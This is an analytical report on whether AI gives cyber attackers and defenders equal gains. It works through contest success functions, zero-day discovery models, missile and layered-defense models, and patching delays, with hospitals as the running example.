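# Do equal AI gains for attackers and defenders leave the balance of power unchanged and raise the stakes?

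## What would it mean for both sides to gain equally from AI?

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and much the same is true of a model that can help design a virus. Scholars of war, who were debating such inventions long before AI, use the term *offense-defense balance* for how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given objective and a given pair of actors. One view is that AI will leave this balance roughly where it is, because attackers and defenders will have the same systems. On this view, each side will have to improve just to keep its current position, while the contest gets more expensive and its worst possible outcome gets worse.

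Suppose that a hacker and a hospital's security team get the same new model on the same day. The hacker makes a living from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hospitals make good targets because they store valuable data, can't tolerate much downtime, and depend on a long chain of suppliers, as Geller (2026) explained in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*.

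Within a day, the hacker can do things that were previously out of reach. Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information, described a real model of this kind, made by Anthropic, in *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*. Mythos can find a zero-day (a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not) and turn it into a working attack, so people without expertise can carry out complex break-ins.

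The hospital's team can run the same search on its own systems and may well find something. Google announced in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). But a flaw stays open until the vendor writes a patch and the hospital tests it and installs it on machines that nurses are using. Many hospitals are already behind on this. *Patching Up*, by Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, draws on 23 interviews at healthcare organizations and device makers, and it starts from frequent reports that connected medical devices run outdated, unpatched software.

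So the hacker has gained a skill. The hospital has gained a longer to-do list and some help in working through it.

### Who wins, and what it costs

Equal gains from AI could change both relative power and the stakes. *Relative power* is how likely each side is to prevail over the other, given what both can do. *Stakes* are what the parties spend and lose in absolute terms, including the worst loss that could occur. People often confuse the two, but simple arithmetic can show the difference.

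Say that hackers make *N* attempts a year on the hospitals of some region. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs the victim *L* on average. The attackers spend *A* on their work and the defenders spend *D*. The expected yearly bill is then

*A* + *D* + *N* × *p* × *L*.

The chance that an attack succeeds, *p*, measures the two sides' relative power in a single attack. If the hackers make ten attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, and a successful attack causes an average loss of one million dollars, the region should expect one successful attack and one million dollars of damage. If the new model lets the hackers make a hundred attempts and improves the hospitals' defenses just enough to keep *p* at one in ten, the region should expect ten successful attacks and ten million dollars of damage, even though the balance of power in each attack is unchanged.

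A jump in *N* is plausible. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argued that a shortage of trained attackers, not of vulnerable targets, has held down the number of cyberattacks. Many organizations went unharmed because nobody with the skills found them worth attacking. If AI substitutes for skilled labor, they lose that protection, no matter how good the hospital's own copy of the model is.

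Even if the average *L* stayed at one million dollars, the largest possible loss could grow from one closed emergency room to the simultaneous failure of every hospital that relies on one supplier. These losses also fall on *bystanders*, people who are exposed to a contest but have taken no part in its escalation, such as patients in diverted ambulances. In November 2026, a hospital in New Hampshire diverted ambulances and postponed elective care during an outage, according to DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). A cyberattack was suspected but not confirmed.

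### Three things "symmetric" can mean

The hacker and the hospital had equal *access* because they got the same tool on the same day. Equal access is a weaker condition than equal *growth in capability*, which would mean that the model multiplied what each side could do by the same factor. Here, *symmetric gain* refers only to equal growth. Equal *effect on outcomes* means that the two sides' relative power is the same after the model arrives as before. People arguing about AI and security often infer equal effect from equal access without considering whether capability grew equally.

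Attackers and defenders don't automatically get equal access to AI. When Mythos appeared, health systems had to press for a place "at the table", according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*). Even equal access doesn't guarantee equal gains. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which software stages a break-in to expose weak points. The tool has similar value for both sides, because a defender can use the results to repair the weak points and an attacker can use them to get in. How much each side gains depends on how much of its remaining work the tool also speeds up.

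Suppose a vendor announces a flaw and publishes a patch. Before AI, a hacker needs 20 days to build a working attack. A hospital needs 40 days to install the patch: 10 days of work to find the affected machines and test the patch, and 30 days of waiting for approvals and for an hour when the machines can go offline. The hospital is exposed for the last 20 of those days.

Then both sides get a model that makes their work ten times faster. The hacker needs two days. The hospital needs one day of work and the same 30 days of waiting, so it is now exposed for 29 days. The hospital is worse off despite the equal speed-up because most of its delay is waiting, which the model doesn't shorten.

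If the waiting had also shrunk tenfold, the hospital would have finished in four days and been exposed for two. In those two days, a hacker working ten times as fast could do what used to take 20 days. Both sides would then have gained equally, and in this simple case the gains would cancel out.

The real figures look more like the lopsided version. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a security researcher describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. The median company took 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before. This compares one fast attacker with a typical defender, so it exaggerates the usual gap. But the researcher remarked that most patch approval processes take more than nine hours to convene, which shows where the defender's time goes.

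Hospitals also have reasons to be slow that attackers don't share. An attacker can profit even if nine in ten attempts fail, but a hospital can't install a patch that crashes one infusion pump in ten. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, pointed out that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance. That makes the tools hard to adopt where reliability is essential, which isn't a constraint for attackers.

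Defenders also differ a great deal from one another. Murphy and Stone separate "leading-edge" organizations, such as the big technology firms, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, understaff security and patch late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. A better model does little for a firm that doesn't install available patches. *The dual use gap*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of who actually receives the defensive benefits.

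None of this makes an attacker's advantage inevitable. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines at the same time under identical conditions. Counting only defenses that kept the service running, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers got in. This is some evidence that the two jobs are about equally hard for an AI when neither side faces organizational delays, though a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Defenders could even gain more than attackers. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that would require AI to reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their power to delay and obstruct intruders. Some hospitals are trying to meet those conditions.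 An executive at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia told Becker's Hospital Review that the health system was setting up same-day patching windows, which would address the kind of delay that lasted 30 days in the invented case.

Equal growth doesn't necessarily help both sides equally. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple mathematical models to show that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if investment is low and the defender benefits if it is high.

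The inference also fails in reverse. Suppose that the rate of successful break-ins stays flat for five years after the model's release. Both sides may have gained equally, or the attackers may have gained far more and the hospitals doubled their security budgets to make up for it. In a reply to *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader writes that defenders should be expected to spend more on defense when attacks become easier, as long as they have resources to spare and can make the change. So *p* can stay steady even when the gains are very unequal, and the difference then appears in *D*.

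### The Red Queen

The usual image for a contest like this comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Alice runs as fast as she can beside the Red Queen and ends up where she started. The Queen tells her that in this country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

Biologists, beginning with Leigh Van Valen in 1973, borrowed the image to describe species whose surroundings consist largely of other evolving species. When a parasite gets better at entering its host, hosts that happen to resist it leave more offspring, and the parasite has to adapt again. In *Red Queen dynamics*, rivals keep improving against each other and none gains a lasting advantage.

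Two sides can keep pace with each other without either becoming more capable. If a hospital changes its passwords every month and a thief steals them every month, both are running in place. Each new password helps against last month's theft, but the passwords are no stronger in December than in January. In *escalation*, both sides' traits or capabilities rise in absolute terms, as when thicker doors are met with heavier drills. The warning that AI raises the stakes depends on escalation, because running in place doesn't by itself give a reason to expect a worse disaster.

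### Four claims in one

The view that AI leaves the balance alone and raises the stakes is really four claims.

1. The gains are equal: AI raises the capability of attackers and defenders by the same factor.
2. Equal gains cancel: if both capabilities rise by the same factor, neither side becomes more likely to prevail.
3. Costs rise anyway: the two sides together spend and lose more than before, even though neither has pulled ahead.
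4. Catastrophe becomes more likely: the chance of a very large loss grows, even if the odds in an ordinary attack do not change.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. If AI doesn't shorten the hospital's 30-day wait, the gains are unequal. The claim that equal gains cancel is conditional, so it could hold even if equal gains never happen, and it could be studied mathematically without evidence from hospitals. Costs might fall if a model does a security analyst's job for a fraction of the salary, since both sides could then keep their positions for less money. And catastrophe could become more likely even as ordinary costs fall, for instance if routine break-ins stop but one flaw in shared software lets attackers into a thousand hospitals at once.

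Showing that the gains are unequal would therefore not refute the warning about stakes, because a large advantage for attackers would also raise costs and could make catastrophe more likely. But the reason for the warning would be different, and so would the remedies.

### One balance for each objective and pair of actors

So far this report has treated the balance between attackers and defenders as a single thing. An essay from The Course Correct, which disputes the hope that defensive technology alone will keep the peace, calls this the most important misconception in the field. It argues the point using three invented countries: flat Countryland, mountainous Nationplace, and Stateground, which has long coasts. The essay expresses each balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, so 3:1 favors the defender and 1:2 favors the attacker.

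| Attacker | Defender | Objective | Attacker's cost : defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Nationplace | half the territory | 3:1 |
| Countryland | Nationplace | all the territory | 1:1 |
| Countryland | Stateground | invasion | 1:2 |
| Nationplace | Countryland | half the territory | 1:6 |

The mountains protect Nationplace better against a limited invasion than a total one, because a total invasion would force its small population to spread out over the whole country. If Nationplace attacks instead, offense has the advantage, because Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack. If either might strike first, the essay multiplies the two balances for half the territory: 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. That favors offense overall, even though Countryland's own attack would take a lot of resources.

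Now Countryland builds walls along its borders and brings the 1:6 up to 1:1. The product becomes 3:1, in favor of defense. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious germs, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so Countryland is now safer from one neighbor but more exposed to the other. If the balance with Stateground falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is about 1:4, which favors offense. The essay concedes that nobody knows whether a mean is the right way to combine conflicts, or whether the worse ones should count for more.

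*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reaches a similar position by reviewing the literature on cyber conflict. In that literature, "balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, money spent, damage done, the power to coerce, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These measures can't be converted into one another, and some can barely be measured at all. For example, estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, and instead asks which way AI would shift each part of the contest.

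The hospital, too, has several balances of power. They vary with the attacker, who could be a teenager with borrowed tools, a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service, and with the objective, such as stealing records or shutting down the wards. The same model could plausibly help the hospital against the teenager, help the gang against the hospital, and change little for the intelligence service, which may already have had the skills to get in.

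## When do equal gains cancel out?

Whether equal gains cancel out depends on how effort turns into success, which differs from one kind of contest to another.

Economists describe this link with a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates an attack's expected success from the efforts of the attacker and defender. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, compare it to the production function of a factory. Labor and steel work together to make cars, but in a conflict each side's inputs work against the other's, and the output is a win for one side and a loss for the other.

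"Effort" can mean troops, money or hours of searching. A better AI model counts as extra effort in the formula. If it lets a hacker search ten times as much code in a day, one hacker counts as ten. The formulas below take the rivals' efforts as given, because how much effort they would *choose* to make is a separate question.

### Multiplying and adding

The most common contest success function is the *ratio form*. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, the attacker succeeds with probability

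*p* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *D*ᵐ).

The exponent *m* sets how much the larger effort counts. If *m* = 1, an attacker with effort 1 has a 25% chance of winning against a defender with effort 3. If a new model multiplies both efforts by ten, the chance is 10 / (10 + 30), which is still 25%. The factor of ten cancels for any *m* because it appears in every term of the fraction. With *m* = 3, for example, the attacker's chance is about 4% both before and after the model arrives.

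The factor also cancels when one side has a built-in advantage. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the formula for this case, an attacker who matches the defender's effort might win 20% of the time instead of 50%. The attacker's chance is still 20% when both efforts grow tenfold, so equal gains can cancel even where attack is much harder than defense.

If the model instead *adds* ten units to each side, the efforts become 11 and 13, and the attacker's chance rises from 25% to 46%. The attacker benefits more because adding the same amount is a larger proportional increase for the side that started with less.

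This can make a large difference. Suppose a lone hacker faces a bank with 300 security staff, again with *m* = 1. The hacker's chance is 1 in 301, or about 0.3%. If each side then gets 100 AI agents, each as capable as one person, the efforts become 101 and 400, and the hacker's chance rises to 20%. Both sides received the same number of agents, but the hacker's capability grew 101-fold while the bank's grew by a third. Equal access to a tool could therefore produce gains that aren't symmetric in the sense used here.

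Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the ratio form is only one of two basic families. In the *difference form*, success depends on how far one side is ahead, measured in units of effort:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*ᵍ),

where *g* = *D* − *A* is the defender's lead and *e* is about 2.718. With efforts of 1 and 3, the lead is 2 and the attacker's chance is 12%. Adding ten to both sides leaves the lead at 2, so nothing changes. Doubling both efforts stretches the lead to 4 and cuts the chance to 2%.

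| Change to efforts of 1 (attacker) and 3 (defender) | Attacker's chance, ratio form (*m* = 1) | Attacker's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| no change | 25% | 12% |
| add 10 to both | 46% | 12% |
| double both | 25% | 2% |
| multiply both by 10 | 25% | about 2 in a billion |

So a symmetric gain leaves relative power unchanged in the ratio form, but in the difference form it helps the side that started with the larger effort win, even if that side is the attacker.

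The ratio form more or less assumes that equal gains cancel, so the ratio column can't be read as proof that they do. According to *New contest success functions* (2014), the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived the ratio and difference forms in 1996 from two different requirements. The ratio form comes from requiring that the odds stay the same when both efforts are multiplied by the same number. The difference form comes from requiring that they stay the same when the same number is added to both. The argument therefore has to be about whether multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged in a real contest.

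### Luck and hiding places

One way to tell whether equal gains cancel out is to ask how chance enters the contest. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews derivations in which each side's performance depends on its effort and on chance, and the side that performs better wins.

Suppose luck multiplies effort, so on a good day you get twice as much out of each hour and on a bad day half as much. If both sides then become ten times as capable, both performances grow tenfold, and whoever would have won still wins. With a suitable distribution of luck, this model gives the ratio form, and luck matters less as *m* rises. As *m* approaches zero, luck alone decides the contest, and as *m* grows without limit, the larger effort always wins.

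Suppose instead that luck adds to effort. For example, a defender might get a fixed boost because a nurse happened to notice a strange email. If both sides become ten times as capable, the stronger side's lead grows tenfold while the nurse's help stays the same size, so luck rarely overturns the lead. With a suitable distribution of luck, this gives the difference form.

A race to find one particular flaw is an example of multiplying luck. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who each take a random time to find a flaw, and more capability shortens that time in proportion. The attacker's chance of finding it first is the attacker's discovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the ratio form with *m* = 1. If AI doubles both rates, both sides find the flaw sooner, but each side's chance of being first stays the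 same.

Hirshleifer, who was thinking about battlefields, had different reasons for choosing between the forms. A side that makes no effort loses everything in the ratio form, however small the opponent's effort, but keeps some chance of winning in the difference form. The ratio form should therefore suit a contest under near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information, and weapons that stay effective. The difference form should suit a contest with refuges, poor information, and a victor who can get tired or distracted.

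Hirshleifer also thought the difference form better captured the value of a slight numerical edge. Its curve is steepest where the two forces are equal, so an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. In the ratio form, the curve is always steepest while the army is still smaller than its enemy.

By Hirshleifer's test, much of cybersecurity has looked more like the difference form. The shortage of skilled attackers that Murphy and Stone described gave many poorly defended organizations a kind of refuge, because they went unnoticed. If AI agents can search every exposed machine on the internet, that refuge shrinks, and the contest could move toward the ratio form, in which a side that makes no effort loses everything. That would change the formula itself, so comparing the two sides' gains would not reveal it.

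### A limited number of flaws

The ratio and difference forms treat a contest as a single clash. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines contests with many points of attack and reaches a different conclusion.

Its simplest model concerns zero-days. Some software contains *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until there are none left to find. The defender patches every flaw that it finds. The attacker's success, *S*, is the number of flaws that only the attacker has found, and its expected value is

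*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

Here, "min" means the smaller of two numbers. The formula uses it because nobody can find more flaws than exist. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Their product is the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives these results:

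| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Share of the attacker's finds that the defender missed | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 50% | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 20% | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

(The last column assumes that each side finds exactly as many flaws as it has units of effort.)

Both sides' capabilities grow by the same factor from row to row, but the gains don't cancel. The attacker's stock of zero-days rises at first because, when each side finds only a few flaws at random, they mostly find different ones. It falls later because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, where growing effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. The end point is *saturation*, where the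 defender covers every route that an attacker could use.

Saturation can happen even if the defender makes less effort than the attacker. If the attacker makes twice the defender's effort, the expected number of zero-days peaks at five, when the attacker has found all ten flaws and the defender has found five. After that, the attacker has nothing more to find, and no zero-days remain once the defender has found all ten.

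In the table, which side benefits from equal growth also depends on how success is measured. Equal growth increases the attacker's number of zero-days up to an effort of 5, but it lowers the chance that a given discovery is still secret throughout the table, which helps the defender. If the attacker needs only one zero-day, the defender's progress makes little difference until the very end of the table. At an effort of 9, the defender has found nine flaws in ten, but the attacker still has a 90% chance of holding a zero-day.

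Security researchers knew a version of this problem before anyone applied it to AI. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) recounts Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favors the attacker, because finding one flaw is easier than finding all of them.

### When saturation is possible

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. For example, a front might have ten points where an army could attack. The attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and at most one unit of force fits at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly.

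In a simple model, a defender spreads its army evenly over ten points, and an attacker chooses where to strike but can fit at most one unit at any point. Each defending unit stops two attacking units. If each army has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, the attacker strikes two points and gets 1.2 units through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there, so nothing gets through and surprise no longer helps the attacker.

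Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- *Local defense superiority.* Where the defender covers a route as fully as possible, an attack along that route almost always fails.
- *Defensive saturation.* With enough investment, the defender covers every route that fully.
- *Gap exploitation.* At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one route where the defender's coverage is much thinner than the attack.
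- *Aggregative success.* The attack as a whole fails if it fails along every route, and achieves something if it succeeds along at least one.

Defensive saturation is the hardest of these conditions to meet. It looks easy in the flaw model because the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if later flaws are harder to find or if the two sides' discoveries overlap. New flaws are a bigger threat to it. In their account, defenders have a decisive advantage if they can find large majorities of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones arrive.

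The model also has defenders patch flaws as soon as they find them. But if a hospital waits 30 days to install a patch, a flaw it knows about can be as dangerous in the meantime as one it doesn't know about.

Overlapping discoveries help the defender. Suppose both sides make an effort of 5 in the ten-flaw model. If their discoveries are unrelated, the attacker expects 2.5 zero-days. If both sides run the same AI model and it returns the same five flaws to each of them, the defender patches all five and the attacker has none. This would be true at every level of effort, so the phase that favors offense would vanish. (If the two sets never overlapped, the attacker would have five.)

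Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might produce more overlap in the flaws found than people searching in their own ways. This leads to the testable prediction that if attackers and defenders use similar AI to find flaws, the defender should already have found more of the flaws the attacker discovers.

Rescorla was much more pessimistic about human searchers. If an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, patching it takes little away from the attacker. The model gives the same result when flaws are plentiful. With 1,000 flaws and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker expects 9.9 zero-days. Doubling both efforts raises this to 19.6, so the defender's extra work makes almost no difference. How much overlap AI produces in real software and how many flaws are left to find are empirical questions.

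### More missiles and more hits

Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. The attacker launches *A* missiles and the defender *D* interceptors, shared out evenly, so that each missile faces *r* = *D*/*A* of them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability *P*, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. A missile survives only if every interceptor aimed at it misses, which happens with probability (1 − *P*)ʳ. The expected number of hits is therefore

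*E*[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)ʳ.

If *P* is 50%, *Q* is 80%, and the defender has two interceptors for each missile, a quarter of the missiles survive and 80% of those hit the ship, so 20% of all missiles hit. If both sides grow tenfold, from 10 missiles and 20 interceptors to 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, the share that hit stays at 20%, but the number of hits rises from two to 20.

This case exactly fits the view that AI leaves the balance of power unchanged and raises the stakes. Both sides have grown by the same factor. Each missile is no more likely to get through than before, but the damage is ten times as great.

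But Garfinkel and Dafoe classify this case as one where growth favors *offense*, because they measure success by the number of hits. The two descriptions don't conflict, because "relative power" can stay level for each attempt and shift for the campaign as a whole. Nothing has changed for an attacker who wants each missile to pay for itself, but an attack meant to sink a ship that can survive five hits would usually have failed before and will now usually succeed.

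To hold the expected number of hits at two, the defender would need between five and six interceptors for each of the 100 missiles, or more than 500 in total, up from 20. The defender's arsenal would have to grow faster than the attacker's to keep the ship as safe as it was.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could instead saturate the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another long before they formed a wall around the ship. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover in place, coordinate their movements, and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation by drones plausible but far from certain.

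Hacking has a version of the missile problem. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models an intruder who has to get past several layers of defense before the defender notices. If both sides speed up by the same factor, say ten, the intruder spends a tenth of the time at each layer and the defender notices ten times as fast. These changes cancel out, so a single attack is as likely to succeed as before, but each attacker can make more attacks in a year.

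Suppose a defense has ten layers and an intruder has a 37% chance of getting past each one. An attack gets through all ten about once in 22,000 attempts. With 1,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 4%. If everyone becomes ten times faster, there are 10,000 attempts a year and the chance rises to about 36%.

Unlike the ship, this defender can easily reduce the risk by adding layers. Each extra layer multiplies the attacker's difficulty, so three more bring the yearly chance of a breach down to about 2%. Lohn finds more generally that a small, steady increase in the number of independent layers can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks.

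The result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If one stolen password opens four layers, they count as one. It also depends on whether attackers learn. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops an attacker only once, so ten layers fall after about twenty attempts. Layers then protect the defender only by giving it more chances to catch the attacker and repair what broke. Even so, Lohn calculates that 15 layers could keep the chance of any breach by 100,000 separate attackers below 5%, if each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break and the defender detects 5% of attempts.

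### What stays fixed while both sides grow

The models give different results mostly because different quantities stay fixed as attack and defense grow. In the flaw model, the number of flaws stays at ten while both sides become more capable. In the missile model, only the probabilities stay the same.

AI could easily change the number of flaws too, since it also writes software. Murphy and Stone cite Lohn's earlier conclusion that AI will likely yield "a larger number of more complex products to defend," though it may also help people design less vulnerable ones. Suppose AI multiplies the number of flaws and both sides' efforts by ten, so that ten flaws and efforts of 5 become 100 flaws and efforts of 50. The defender still misses half of what the attacker finds, but the attacker now expects 25 zero-days instead of 2.5, so the flaw model behaves like the missile model. The defender gets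 closer to saturation only if its searching grows faster than the number of flaws.

Even in the ratio form, equal gains don't cancel out if the formula includes a constant. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version that allows for draws, as if nature were a third party with a constant supply of weapons. In its simplest form, the attacker's chance of winning is *A* / (1 + *A* + *D*). If the attacker's effort is 1 and the defender's is 3, the attacker wins 20% of the time and another 20% of contests end in a draw. If both efforts are multiplied by ten, the attacker wins 24% of the time and only 2% of contests end in a draw. The defender is still three times as likely to win as the attacker, but most of the contests that would have been draws now produce a winner.

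Cosandal and colleagues give a more dramatic example. In their model, flaws appear at a steady rate, and the defender has to find each one and then work through a queue of patches. Meanwhile, attackers gather around every unpatched flaw, and each attacker draws in others. The outcome is a race between three rates:

| | Growth of attackers per flaw | Defender's discovery rate | Defender's patching rate, after keeping up with new flaws |
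|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Attack and defense both doubled | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Before AI, the defender's discovery and patching rates both exceed the attackers' growth rate, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before the patch arrives. After the doubling, patching is far faster than it needs to be, but the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate. The average number of exploits then has no upper limit, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to be exploited an enormous number of times.

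The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which they join minus the rate at which they leave after using the flaw. The paper doubles the joining rate from 0.40 to 0.80 but holds the leaving rate at 0.25, so growth more than triples, from 0.15 to 0.55. It also holds fixed the rate at which new flaws appear. If both fixed rates double too, the formula gives 34 exploits again, because the whole system runs twice as fast.

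The number of hackers is limited, so "unbounded" shouldn't be taken literally. The paper also studies a variant in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, which rules out endless exponential growth. For real defenders, too, speeding up one part of the job can leave another part as the bottleneck.

One side's progress can also reduce the other's. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to make the defender's existing tools less effective, for example by learning to evade a detector. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success before either side invests in AI. With invented but reasonable numbers, a large and equal investment on both sides would cut that chance to about 2% if the defender's tools stayed fully effective. If each unit of the attacker's investment also weakens those tools, the defender's 99 units of protection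 can end up only as effective as one, and the attack's chance of success can rise to 56%.

Defenders can reduce this loss by attacking their own systems first and fixing what they find. Bono argues they can't eliminate it, because an attacker can adapt at once, while a defender has to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything.

### Which model fits a real contest?

Battle statistics haven't settled the choice between the formulas. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, although economists had estimated factory production functions for decades. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, found no consensus on which of the two classic forms was more plausible, and built a formula that includes both as limiting cases. So for most contests, we have to choose a formula based on how the contest works.

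A single hospital probably faces several kinds of contest between attackers and defenders at once. Its infusion pumps may run software that the maker no longer adds features to. The number of flaws in that software is finite and can only fall, so defenders with good enough AI could in principle find them all. Equal gains would then eventually favor defenders, provided that somebody writes and installs the patches. The hospital's records system, however, might get new features every month. Each update brings new flaws, and if AI speeds up the updates as much as the search for flaws, defenders get no closer to finding them all.

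Fraudulent emails are more like missiles, because there's no finite list of lies for the hospital to work through. Suppose its filters catch all but one in a thousand, and better AI on both sides leaves that rate unchanged. If attackers go from sending 1,000 emails a month to 100,000, the staff will see a hundred convincing fakes a month instead of one, and a thief who wants a single password needs only one of them to work.

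## What does a race cost if neither side pulls ahead?

The formulas in the last section took each side's effort as given, but real rivals consider each other when deciding how much to spend. Whether costs rise when neither side pulls ahead depends on those decisions.

### Two rivals and one prize

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. (This is the ratio form with *m* = 1.) A rival that spends *x* against an opponent that spends *y* can expect to gain

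*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Each rival keeps spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. For the rival spending *x*, another dollar adds *V* × *y* / (*x* + *y*)², so it stops where that equals 1. The rivals are identical, so they stop at the same amount. Setting *x* = *y* gives *V* / (4*x*) = 1, or *x* = *V*/4, so together they spend half the prize's value.

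With a prize of $1 million, each rival spends $250,000, wins half the time, and comes out $250,000 ahead on average. If they had tossed a coin instead, each would have expected $500,000. They could agree to spend only $100,000 each, and each would then expect $400,000. But either could break the agreement, spend about $216,000, win 68% of the time, and expect about $468,000. Spending $250,000 each is the only arrangement in which neither rival has a reason to change its spending.

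Attackers and defenders rarely have the same amount at stake. If a break-in would earn a gang $1 million and cost a hospital $4 million, then by the same reasoning the gang spends $160,000, the hospital spends $640,000, and the gang gets in 20% of the time. The hospital's expected cost is $1.44 million, made up of $640,000 for security and $800,000 in expected losses.

### Better tools, same budget

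Now give both rivals a better AI model. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of this branch of economics, gives the effort that each of *n* equal rivals chooses:

effort = *m* × (*n* − 1) × *V* / (*n*² × *c*).

Here *c* is the cost of one unit of effort. A rival's spending is its effort times *c*, so *c* cancels out, and each rival spends *m*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² no matter how good its tools are.

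For example, suppose an hour of searching code for flaws costs $100, and AI cuts that to $10. Each rival's $250,000 used to buy 2,500 hours and now buys 25,000. An extra dollar buys ten times as many hours, but the opponent also has ten times as many, so that dollar gives the same advantage as before and neither rival has a reason to change its budget.

In this model, equal gains in productivity don't raise spending, which contradicts the simplest version of the view that AI makes the contest more expensive. Losses can still rise, because the same money now buys ten times as much attack and defense. In the missile example, ten times as many missiles and interceptors meant ten times as many hits on the ship.

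Other changes do raise spending:

| Change | Total spending | Total effort (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none (two rivals, *V* = $1 million, *m* = 1) | $500,000 | 1 |
| both rivals become ten times as productive | $500,000 | 10 |
| the prize doubles | $1 million | 2 |
| *m* rises to 1.5, so a small lead counts for more | $750,000 | 1.5 |
| ten rivals compete instead of two | $900,000 | 1.8 |

With *m* = 1, *n* rivals together use up (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which approaches all of it as more join. Raising *m* also increases this share. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), two rivals can expect to gain nothing once *m* reaches 2, because together they spend as much as the prize is worth. With three rivals, this happens at *m* = 1.5.

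### Which of these does AI change?

The strongest case is that AI increases the number of rivals. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, and Bono argues that open models, rented AI services and ready-made attack kits have put AI-assisted attacks within reach of every kind of attacker. But the formula for *n* rivals only partly fits this, because it assumes that one winner takes the whole prize. It describes gangs racing to be first into the same company. If ten gangs can each rob the same hospital in turn, there are ten prizes, and the hospital is worse off than the formula implies.

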